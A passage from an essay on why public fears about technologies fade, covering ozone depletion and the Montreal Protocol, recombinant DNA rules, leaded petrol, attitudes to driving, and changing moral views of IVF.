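ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first removes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then gives up that oxygen, which frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone protects people by absorbing much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

The 1974 account was correct but incomplete. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, far more than anyone had predicted. Researchers later found that reactions on the surface of icy clouds convert chlorine into more destructive forms. Some scientists still thought that changes in air movement might explain the loss. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, which was strong evidence that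 chlorine was responsible.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September of that year. They first agreed to halve the production of the main CFCs, and later agreements ended nearly all of it. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s and has since slowly fallen. In 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues reported in *Science* that the Antarctic ozone hole had begun to heal.

In the 2009 study *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues used a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate what the protocol prevented. The model combined ozone chemistry with winds, temperature and sunlight. It simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated the chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065.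 The radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

The figure for 2065 depends heavily on the assumed growth, which would double production about every 23 years. People would probably have cut production once they saw ozone disappearing over their own cities. The simulation therefore shows what would have happened if nobody had ever responded, which is not the most likely history without the protocol. But we need that comparison to tell whether a panic faded because the technology was harmless or because people adapted.

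Simulating a shorter period reduces the uncertainty about how fast emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) estimated that without the protocol the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013. They also estimated that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2011.

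Ozone is a clear case of adaptation. The evidence is better than for Y2K because scientists measured the damage as it happened, confirmed its cause and then saw the trend reverse after CFC production fell. If CFCs were harmless to ozone, we would not expect the hole to appear as chlorine rose and begin to heal as chlorine fell.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying a gene from a tumour virus or for a toxin might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

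In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists generally observed it.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed that most experiments could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and that a few were too dangerous to perform. The safeguards included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

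The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned these principles into rules in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned several types of experiment. They applied to research with NIH funding, though other agencies and many companies followed them.

Nobody could yet tell whether the safeguards were preventing harm or were unnecessary, so researchers tested the danger directly. Volunteers swallowed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. In a high-security laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, although a tiny amount of the virus itself would have infected them.

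NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in 1980. By 1982, scientists could do most of the common experiments with ordinary laboratory precautions, and far more laboratories were using the technique. If the original safeguards had been protecting people from a serious danger, illness should have appeared as more people did more experiments with less protection. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had carried out countless experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident.

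This is good evidence that the feared harm from ordinary work with K-12 was slight, but it does not show that every fear behind the moratorium was groundless. NIH relaxed the rules first for the experiments that looked safest, and it kept strict containment for work with dangerous microbes. Many laboratories also continued to use K-12, which survives poorly in people, so one safeguard remained. And a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence about a cancer that might take decades to appear than about an infection that would make laboratory workers ill within a week.

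The moratorium could still have been sensible. It delayed some experiments for about seven months when nobody had tested the danger. The guidelines lasted longer and cost more, but NIH could loosen them step by step, so it did not have to either keep all the safeguards or abandon them at once.

### Four ways to find the missing comparison

When everyone takes precautions, the right-hand column of the table at the start of this section is empty. Investigators can fill it by looking for people who took none, calculating what would have happened without precautions, exposing a small part of the system to the danger, or withdrawing the precautions gradually.

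*Untreated comparison groups* are the most direct evidence, provided that they faced the same danger and really were untreated. Americans without the swine flu vaccine are a good comparison because so few of their neighbours had it either. If nearly everyone else had been immune, the virus could not have spread easily, and the unvaccinated would have been safe even from a dangerous strain. Italy is a weaker comparison for Y2K because precautions taken elsewhere reached it too, since its utilities used equipment that foreign companies had helped to repair. Researchers can address this problem by looking for groups that the precautions could not have reached, or by measuring how much protection each group received.

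Known mechanisms can help when no untreated group exists, as with the ozone layer. They can also show that something is harmless, as they did for saccharin. But a mechanism may be incomplete. Before 1985, a calculation that left out the icy clouds would have greatly underestimated ozone loss over Antarctica. Confidence in a mechanism should therefore depend on whether it has correctly predicted measurements that were not used to build it.

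*Tests before the event* work when people can reproduce the danger on a small scale, as Chrysler did by changing its clocks. They reveal less about how thousands of systems will affect one another. Engineers could test parts of the American grid, but not the whole grid at midnight on the actual date. When someone asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute after the new year why he had not told the public that the grid would keep working, he replied, according to Umpleby, that the engineers had been fairly confident but might have missed something.

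Removing safeguards in stages lets people observe the effect of each change instead of making a single guess. It is suitable only when any harm would appear quickly, remain small and stop once people restored the safeguard. NIH could lower the containment level for one class of experiments and raise it again if someone fell ill. Governments could not sensibly allow CFC production to resume as a test, because the chemicals would stay in the atmosphere for decades after the test ended.

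Most of this evidence is much easier to collect before everyone is protected. In 1999, a government could have paid a few hundred ordinary offices to leave their computers unrepaired, with staff ready to step in, and recorded what went wrong in January 2000. That would have cost a tiny fraction of the repair bill. Quiggin and Thomas could then have argued about a count of actual failures instead of the example of Italy.

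## Habituation: getting used to a harm that continues

Habituation should be easier to recognise than harmlessness or adaptation, because the harm continues and can still be counted. An investigator must also show that people knew about the harm and came to mind it less, even though nothing had made it more acceptable.

*Habituation* is a term from psychology for the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A sea slug pulls in its gill when something touches it, but if the touch is repeated without doing damage, the slug pulls it in less each time. A strong shock elsewhere on its body brings the response back, so the slug isn't just tired. The response also recovers if the touching stops for a while. Ignoring a harmless touch saves effort, so habituation usually serves an animal well.

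Habituation has a looser meaning when we apply it to a society. A slug feels every touch, but people may never notice a harm, in which case they can't get used to it. A society's members also change over time. Parents who grew up with heating panels in the house may think nothing of a winter cough without ever having been alarmed by one. Concern can therefore fall from one generation to the next without any individual becoming less sensitive. Because the harm is real, it continues to affect people who ignore it.

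### Familiarity and dread

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the early research on how people judge technological dangers. In one study, he and his colleagues asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 qualities, such as how new they were, how well science understood them and whether they could kill many people at once. Most of the ratings fell into two groups. One, *dread risk*, covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom they hurt. The other, *unknown risk*, covered hazards that were new, invisible or slow to do damage.

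Dread predicted people's judgements best. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. If unfamiliarity were the main thing that frightened them, the scores for unknown risk should have been the best predictor.

People also still saw cars as dangerous despite being familiar with them. Slovic reported how several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked motor vehicles second, members of a business club third, students fifth and experts first. People can evidently know that driving is dangerous and feel little urge to do anything about it. Habituation may change how much people mind a danger without changing how large they think it is, and a survey that measures only the perceived size of a risk would miss that change.

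Slovic found that familiarity affects how people react to accidents. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because people feel they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country, because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

These surveys compared different hazards at about the same time. Trains differ from reactors in much more than age, so the comparison can't show that people grow calmer as a technology spreads. *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level* (Lima, Barnett and Vala, 2005) compared countries instead. It used a survey from 2000, with representative samples from 25 countries, to measure how threatening to the environment people in each country, on average, considered various technologies and activities. It then compared these averages with economic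 data on how common each technology was in the country and how fast it was growing.

Lima and colleagues found that people saw less danger in a technology where it was already common, which they call a normalization effect, and more where it was growing fast, a sensitivity effect. Perceived risk was highest in countries where a technology was still rare but had recently spread a lot. Environmental awareness helped to explain these associations, and the researchers concluded that the mere presence of a technology does not make people calm.

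We would expect this pattern if societies get used to technologies, but it could have other explanations. Countries with many cars are mostly rich, and rich countries can afford cleaner engines and stricter inspections. People there may worry less because each car does less damage, which would be adaptation. Or fear may have come first, and worried voters may have kept a technology rare. A snapshot of 25 countries can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, we need a case where someone measured both the harm and the response to it over many years.

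### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped it from igniting too early in the engine, a fault called knock. The new fuel went on sale in 1923. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and its advertising.

Needleman and Gee describe the poisoning of workers in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In late October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's laboratories in New Jersey began to hallucinate and ran around the plant saying that people were coming at him. He died within days. Four of his colleagues died soon afterwards, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other sites. At DuPont's plant, where the *New York Times* found more than 300 cases of poisoning, workers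 spoke of the "house of butterflies" because so many of them saw imaginary insects.

Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets. New York and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. The companies blamed the workers for carelessness and insisted that the public faced no danger. The federal Bureau of Mines supported them with a report on animal tests, but General Motors had paid for the tests, and the bureau had agreed to submit its drafts to the Ethyl Corporation for approval.

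In May 1925, while sales were suspended, the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. The president of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that a factory could control its own conditions but nobody could control a whole country.

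The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of scientists, who had seven months to study 252 men. The committee compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with factory workers exposed to heavy lead dust. After about two years of exposure, the drivers showed no sign of having absorbed extra lead. Garage workers who handled the fuel had absorbed slightly more than other garage workers, but none had clear symptoms. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, as long as proper regulations controlled the fuel.

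The committee knew it had shown little, and warned that wider use might create very different conditions and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease. It said the investigation must continue. It had studied only adult men, so it had learned nothing about children. The drivers in both groups also worked in Dayton and so breathed much of the same air.

The government let the investigation lapse, and the alarm faded before most of the damage was done. According to Needleman and Gee, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors funded all research on the additive for the next 40 years, and for most of that time lead poisoning virtually disappeared as a public health issue. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that leaded fuel made up 90 percent of all American petrol between 1930 and 1976. By 1973 American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year.

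### How the harm came to light

The industry's leading expert during the quiet decades was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory began with a gift from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. Kehoe found lead in the bodies of factory workers who didn't handle the additive. Critics objected that everyone in the factory was breathing its fumes, so he went to a remote farming village in Mexico and found lead in the villagers too. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless at ordinary levels.

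The geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that Kehoe had no unexposed people to compare with. While working out the age of the Earth, Patterson had become expert at keeping stray lead out of his samples. He and his colleagues measured lead in ancient ice from Greenland, in fish from deep water and in very old human remains. By their measurements, modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson proposed that scientists call modern levels "typical" instead of "normal", and keep "natural" for levels from before the pollution.

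As with the millennium bug, there was no good comparison, because everyone was exposed to lead and nobody could see what health would be like without it. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8 percent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health agencies now intervene at 3.5 micrograms. In the 1960s they considered a child's level elevated only if it was 60 or higher.

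Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural, but he hadn't measured what it did to children. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the account above, published a study of milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Those with more lead in their teeth had IQs about five points lower on average. Such a comparison can mislead if poorer families live nearer to busy roads, and the industry attacked the study fiercely. But other research also supported the link. In a later analysis of seven studies that had followed children over time, a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms was associated with a loss of about six IQ points. The next 10 micrograms were associated with a considerably smaller loss.

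The American phase-out of leaded petrol had already begun by 1979, partly because carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce lead to protect health, and the courts upheld the order in 1976 after the industry sued. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995. According to AlphaGalileo's *Global lead exposure still costs trillions and endangers children, NUS study finds*, the world stopped using leaded petrol in road vehicles in 2021.

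McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824,097,690 points. That is an average of 2.6 points per person, according to HealthDay's *Many U.S. Adults Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022). The total is more precise than the evidence allows, since nobody tested a national sample of children before 1976 and the researchers had to estimate earlier lead levels. It also includes the effects of lead from paint and pipes. Even if the true figure were half as large, the harm would be enormous, yet the subject had dropped out of public debate for more than a generation.

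### Ignorance, industry influence and habituation

Leaded petrol is a poor example of habituation, even though the alarm faded and people drove for decades without complaint as the harm grew. Habituation requires people to know about a harm, and most drivers in 1950 had no idea that their exhaust was affecting children's minds. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* notes that doctors had recognised severe lead poisoning for centuries, but that even experts had no convincing evidence of lower IQ at fairly low exposures until 1979. A loss of a few points has no visible symptoms, so a parent can't see it in one child, and a teacher can't see it in a class where every child has lost about the same amount.

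Ignorance explains much of the silence, but not why the ignorance lasted, because Henderson and others had said in 1925 what researchers should look for. It lasted mainly because of the industry, which paid for the research. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls Kehoe the industry's designated spokesman. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission declared Ethyl petrol entirely safe and ordered competitors to stop criticising it. After Patterson's article appeared, visitors from the Ethyl Corporation offered him money for research that would favour their product. He refused, and then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

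Needleman fought the industry for much of his career, so his account is not neutral. But the committee asked for more research in its report, and the government is as much to blame as the companies for not providing it. The companies funded the only studies of the product for 40 years because nobody else paid for any.

One way to check whether the public had also become indifferent is to tell people about the harm. If they were silent because they didn't know about it, they should object, but if they are habituated, the news should make little difference.

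Britain's campaign against leaded petrol came close to testing how deep public indifference to a continuing harm was. In 1981 the government decided to reduce the lead in petrol but ruled out lead-free fuel. A new group called CLEAR, the Campaign for Lead-Free Air, then publicised the scientific evidence and lobbied politicians, with a millionaire's support. In April 1983 a royal commission recommended that all new cars run on lead-free petrol as soon as practicable, and the government accepted within half an hour. An election was near, and ministers plainly thought voters would care. Public indifference could hardly have been deep if one campaign could have this effect in two years.

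Habituation is easier to find among experts and officials. Kehoe treated lead as safe because he found it in everyone, the mistake Patterson meant to prevent by using the word "typical". The British government made a similar mistake in 1982. It set the blood level at which doctors should act at 25 micrograms, after a survey had shown that the vast majority of the population was already below that. The government may have chosen this level simply to avoid doing anything, but it still treated the usual amount of lead as acceptable.

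Concern about lead has faded again, this time because people wrongly believe the danger is over. The World Bank's *A world without lead* estimates that children worldwide lost 765 million IQ points to lead from all sources in 2019, 95 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. Bjorn Larsen, who led an earlier World Bank analysis, told The Examination that most people thought the problem had been solved and that it had become "a forgotten issue". People who think so have mistaken a partial adaptation for a complete one, rather than become used to the harm.

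Leaded petrol is a worse precedent than true habituation would be for anyone who cites faded alarm as evidence that a technology is safe. People who are used to a harm can at least be reminded of what they already know, but between 1926 and 1965 almost nobody was in a position to remind the public about leaded petrol.

### Driving and double standards

Road deaths are a better place to look for habituation, because everyone knows about them. Ian Walker, a psychologist at Swansea University, thinks people judge driving more leniently than other dangerous or unpleasant activities. He and his colleagues call this *motonormativity*, which he defines in Streetsblog's *Where does motonormativity come from and which country has it worst* (2025) as a shared unconscious assumption that transport is fundamentally about cars.

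To test the idea, Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, wrote five statements about driving and changed a word or two in each to make it about something else. In October 2016, the polling company YouGov randomly assigned 1,053 British adults to the driving version and 1,104 to the other. In the second group, 75 percent agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes, while 17 percent of the first group agreed with the matching statement about driving and car fumes.

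In *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, Goddard (2024) repeated the experiment with about 400 Americans and slightly different wording. The table gives the share of Americans who agreed with each version. The last column shows the size of the British difference as a phi coefficient, which is 0 when the wording makes no difference and 1 when it completely determines the answer.

| Statement | Agreed, driving version (US) | Agreed, other version (US) | Difference in Britain (phi) |
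|---|---|---|---|
| If someone leaves a car / belongings in the street, a theft is their own fault and police needn't act | 2% | 36% | 0.53 |
| A delivery driver / chef may bend a few rules for the sake of the business | 9% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Anyone driving / working has to accept the risk of serious injury | 75% | 34% | 0.35 |
| There is no point expecting people to drive / drink less, so society must accept the consequences | 28% | 15% | 0.23 |
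| People shouldn't drive / smoke where others have to breathe the fumes | 20% | 94% | 0.64 |

The results were very similar in the two countries, and a British study by Frost and Hobbs in 2024 reproduced the effect. But the statements in a pair differ in more than the subject. A locked car at the kerb is where its owner meant to leave it, while a bag on the pavement looks lost or abandoned. Walker and colleagues say they picked questions likely to reveal a difference. That is a reasonable way to show that double standards exist, but it makes the average gap a poor measure of how common they are.

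A larger study suggests that they are patchy. In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) surveyed 2,035 people in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. This time everyone rated both versions of each statement on a seven-point scale. The survey kept the pair about fumes, took a pair about noise from Frost and Hobbs's work, and added three new pairs.

| Subject of the pair | Average gap, in points | More lenient towards |
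|---|---|---|
| Car fumes and cigarette smoke | 2.15 | Driving |
| Loud cars and loud music | 0.39 | Driving |
| Responsibility for harm done with vehicles and with dangerous machinery | 0.29 | Driving |
| Whether deaths from traffic and from disease are unavoidable | 0.43 | Disease |
| Using other people's taxes to support drivers and cyclists | 0.91 | Cycling |

Only the gap about fumes was large, and two of the five pairs went against the theory. People were slightly less inclined to call traffic deaths unavoidable than deaths from disease, which we would not expect of a public resigned to road deaths. Answers to the five pairs were also only weakly related. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that approaches 1 when questions measure a single attitude, was 0.28. Walker and te Brömmelstroet acknowledge that better questions probably exist. Dutch people showed less bias towards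 driving on the combined score than British or American people, but the samples were not representative of the three countries.

The experiments also show only how people judge cars now, while habituation means that people once minded more. Nobody put these statements to the public in 1920, when cars were new and the death rate per mile was more than 20 times today's. People may have become more lenient as they got used to cars, or they may have excused driving from the start because they wanted to drive.

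### Putting up with a harm because it is worth it

One objection is that people can accept a harm without being numb to it. Cars take them to work, to hospital and to their friends. Someone can be sorry about every road death and still believe that life without cars would be worse. The objection is especially strong for the question about fumes, because a lorry may be bringing food to the people nearby, whereas a smoker in a crowd does nothing for them.

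The engineer Chauncey Starr turned this idea into a general method in 1969. He assumed that societies arrive by trial and error at a roughly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of an activity. If so, we can learn which risks are acceptable by looking at which ones people have long accepted. Slovic's surveys cast doubt on this, because people told him that the current risks of most activities were too high. But they could ask for less risk in a survey without paying for it, and they might have refused if they had to pay.

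The defence fails for leaded petrol because people can't weigh a harm they don't know about, and the children who bore most of it had no say. A few insiders did make the trade-off, on behalf of everyone else. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, publicly declared the fuel safe in 1925. A week before the conference, he had written privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted to stop its use, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

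Keeping lead in gasoline was also a bad trade. The EPA estimated that removing it would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement put the figure at a million. Even at $100 a barrel, the EPA's figure comes to about $1.1 billion a year. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the IQ each year's American children gained from lower blood lead is worth $100 billion to $300 billion. The comparison is rough, because it omits the cost of converting refineries, and some of the gain came from removing lead from food cans and paint. But correcting for these would have to change the figures enormously to reverse the result. Engineers had also known since before 1925 that alcohol would prevent engine knock, though it cost more at the time.

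Driving is harder to judge, because its benefits are large and everyone knows about the deaths. Some of the evidence fits the idea that people accept the harm in exchange for the benefits. In the British experiment, 31 percent of non-drivers, who have less to gain from driving, agreed that people shouldn't drive where others must breathe the fumes, compared with 18 percent of drivers. (Both figures exceed the overall 17 percent, so the researchers must have calculated them on a different base.) The Dutch result fits too, since a car is worth less to someone who can easily cycle. But most non-drivers did not object to the fumes, and they answered three of the other four driving statements much as drivers did. Walker and colleagues infer that non-drivers have absorbed the drivers' point of view, but non-drivers may also just value buses and deliveries.

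Seat belts are stronger evidence that people tolerate road deaths for reasons besides the benefits of driving. Fastening a belt takes seconds, can prevent a death and gives up none of those benefits, yet most Americans didn't do it until the law required them to. Underestimating the risk to themselves could explain this, and so could habituation.

Better evidence would come from watching how people respond when a harm doubles or a safer substitute appears at the same price. Someone who accepts the harm in exchange for a benefit should know roughly how large it is, and should want to reconsider in either case. A habituated person won't have kept track of the harm and will carry on as before. People may also drop an objection because their values have changed, in which case they should be able to say what they now think is right and apply it to other technologies.

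Researchers could also fix the matched questions. Half of the subjects would read about an imaginary machine with the same benefits, deaths and fumes as the car, all equally well established, and say whether a country should adopt it. The other half would read the same figures about cars and say whether a country should keep them. Some difference would be reasonable, because cities already depend on cars and giving them up would be expensive. To allow for that, the researchers could ask both groups how much they would pay to prevent a tenth of the deaths. If people would pay much less to prevent the same number of deaths from cars than from the unfamiliar machine, the benefits of driving could not explain the difference.

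## When people change their moral judgement of a technology

Some parents might have objected to the heating panels because they separated families, rather than because of coughs. Before the panels, a family spent winter evenings together in the one warm room, and now each child stays upstairs. Families did stop sitting together, and thirty years later they have not started again. Nobody complains, because people no longer think a family ought to spend its evenings in one room.

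*Moral revision* is a change in the standard by which people judge a technology, rather than a change in its effects. It differs from getting used to a physical harm, because people who have revised their standard no longer think there is anything to object to. They may be right or wrong about that, but counting patients can't settle the question.

### Two arguments about what people will come to accept

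In 2007 two Dutch scholars of technology, Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, catalogued the moral arguments that recur whenever a new technology appears. They argued that everyday morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without noticing. For example, it doesn't normally occur to anyone to kill an annoying colleague. When a new technology disturbs a routine, people have to argue about something they used to take for granted. They call the unnoticed routine "cold" and the open dispute "hot".

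Two of the arguments in their catalogue concern how disputes subside. According to the *habituation argument*, a technology may offend present morals, but people will reconsider once they are used to it and know what it can and cannot do. Its proponents often cite the contraceptive pill. Here "habituation" means that people revise their moral judgement, not that they react less to a continuing harm.

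People who make the opposite argument, the *argument from moral corruption*, agree that the public will come to accept the technology, but they see that acceptance as the danger. In the slippery-slope form of the argument, a harmless first use leads over time to uses that would appal people today. In the other form, which Swierstra and Rip call colonisation, the technology spreads from a setting where it does good to settings where it doesn't belong. For example, a brain implant that lets paralysed patients communicate might later be used as a substitute for drugs or as a means of controlling people.

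Both arguments predict that acceptance will rise, so a poll showing a rise doesn't favour either one. They differ on whether people have learned something or lost some of their moral sensitivity. A company can also use the habituation argument as a tactic, by waiting for morals to adjust. The Dutch Embryo Act included a version of this. It banned the creation of embryos for research and required a review after five years to see whether moral views had changed.

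In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) find the idea of disturbed routines too simple. People can change a routine with little argument, much as they pick up new habits after moving to a city, and a technology can cause a fierce dispute before anybody has used it. Nickel and colleagues point to periods of moral uncertainty, when people do not know which values apply or how. People who reached a view by arguing through their uncertainty should have reasons that others can examine, while those who merely drifted may have no reasons to offer.

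### Leon Kass's case against IVF

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and transferring the embryo to a womb. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Writers now cite IVF as a precedent for fears that fade. An article in The Conversation, for example, used it to put worries about gene editing in perspective.

The American physician and biochemist Leon Kass made one of the most careful cases against IVF in a 1971 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the U.S. Congress later reprinted. He wrote that nobody knew whether the children would be deformed, sterile or mentally disabled. Researchers had produced apparently normal mice and rabbits but had not looked systematically for defects, and they had not succeeded with monkeys. Even if they did, he argued, only human births could show the risk to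 humans, so the first children would be experimental subjects who had never consented.

Kass expected the reply that all new medicine is risky. He answered that a patient may accept a dangerous treatment, and parents may accept one for a sick child, because the patient stands to benefit. But IVF does not treat any illness in the child, who does not exist yet. He concluded that it is wrong to give someone life and unknown hazards in the same act, and that doctors should not use IVF until they knew it caused no more defects than ordinary conception.

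His other objection would apply even if IVF injured no one. He argued that infertility is not a disease in the usual sense, so a doctor who provides a baby by IVF is treating a desire. He called the desire perfectly normal, but thought that regarding its fulfilment as medicine would weaken the bond between having children and being married. He also came to stress where IVF might lead. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Genetic Genie*, he believed that the road from IVF "leads all the way to the world of designer babies".

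### The children's health

About 12 million children have been born after assisted reproduction, according to *Thematic analysis of a United Kingdom-wide survey to explore women's perceptions*. Most are healthy, but the evidence does not quite meet Kass's standard. *Reproductive genetics and health* cites a review of 21 studies in which 7.1 percent of children conceived by ICSI had a malformation, compared with 4.0 percent of children conceived naturally. ICSI is a later form of IVF in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg. A meta-analysis, *Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology*, also found that birth defects were slightly more common after assisted reproduction, and that the risk was lower after ordinary IVF than after ICSI.

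Some of this difference probably comes from the parents, since infertile couples tend to be in poorer health. A fairer comparison is with children whose parents had trouble conceiving but managed without treatment. In one such comparison, reported in *Imprinting Disorders and Epigenetic Alterations in Children Conceived by Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, adolescents conceived by IVF or ICSI had poorer blood vessel function but those conceived without treatment did not, which suggests that the procedure itself has some effect. *In vitro fertilization and long-term child health and development*, however, describes the findings on long-term health as inconsistent. It also links many of the early problems, such as premature birth, to twins and triplets, which clinics can mostly avoid by transferring one embryo at a time.

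If the ICSI figures are accurate and the procedure causes the whole difference, about 3 more children in 100 have a malformation than otherwise would, and 93 have none. The fear of widespread deformity was wrong, though there was probably a smaller risk. *Investigating the Association of Assisted Reproduction Techniques and Adverse Perinatal Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found raised risks but still concluded that couples should not be discouraged.

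These results don't refute Kass's argument about consent, because nobody had them in 1978. He objected to taking the gamble, and a gamble can be wrong even if it turns out well. A better reply is that the child could not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that IVF made the child worse off. Kass (1998) dismissed a similar defence of human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He wrote that it is common sense that people can harm a child in the act of conceiving it, for instance by passing on the AIDS virus. His reply is strong when the harm is severe, but a slightly raised risk in an otherwise good life is much easier to justify.

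### What people thought of IVF, then and now

| Date and country | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969, United States | Whether producing test-tube babies was "against God's will" | A majority said it was |
| August 1978, United States | Whether people opposed IVF as "not natural" or favoured it because it helped childless couples | 60% in favour, 28% opposed |
| 1981, Australia | Whether people approved of IVF for infertile married couples | 77% approved |
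| 2001, Australia | The same | 86% approved |
| May 2024, United States | Whether IVF was morally acceptable or morally wrong | 82% acceptable, 10% wrong |
| May 2025, United States | The same, with "not a moral issue" as a third answer | 42% acceptable, 9% wrong, 47% not a moral issue |

Opinion appears to have reversed between the 1969 Harris poll, quoted in Reason's *Americans Afraid of Genome-Editing to Cure Sick Kids*, and the 1978 Gallup poll. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) dates the Gallup interviews to 4–7 August 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth, which was too soon for people to have got used to IVF. If people did change their minds, a more likely reason is that they had seen a healthy baby and learned how much her parents wanted her. The wording may also explain part of the difference, because Gallup gave supporters a sympathetic reason and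 opponents only one reason, that IVF was unnatural.

The Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of human genetic engineering, complains that some people have rewritten the history of IVF, forgetting that many greeted the first birth with wonder and hope. The 1978 poll supports this. IVF had serious critics, but most Americans were not in a panic when it arrived, so there was less fear to fade than people usually assume.

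The Australian polls are the best evidence of a slow change, because interviewers asked the same question 14 times. Approval dropped by 8 points in 1982, after bad publicity about discarded embryos, and then recovered. Over the longer term it rose modestly from an already high level, averaging about 75 percent from 1982 to 1997 and 86 percent in 2000 and 2001.

*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that almost half of Americans surveyed in 2025 said IVF was not a moral issue. In Swierstra and Rip's terms, the subject has gone cold for those people. But 14 percent of adults under 30 called IVF wrong, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 and over. If growing up with a technology were enough to make people accept it, the younger group should object least.

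One objection to IVF, that it leads to the destruction of embryos, has hardly faded. IVF usually creates more embryos than a couple needs, and clinics often destroy the rest. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 49 percent of Americans found this morally acceptable in 2024 and 43 percent did not. In February of that year, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that state law treated embryos as children, and clinics there stopped offering IVF until the state passed a law to protect them from prosecution. Many people evidently accept IVF but object to destroying embryos, which clinics routinely do as part of it.

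### Where the rules drew the line

Rules also record changes in moral judgement, because lawmakers have to write down the standards they apply. American regulations barred federal support for IVF research until the HEW Ethics Advisory Board had judged whether it was ethical. In 1979 the board found it acceptable under certain conditions, including that researchers transfer only embryos made from the egg and sperm of a lawfully married couple. The government let the board lapse in 1980 and funded no such research for years, while private clinics went ahead with IVF. Those clinics now treat single women and same-sex couples.

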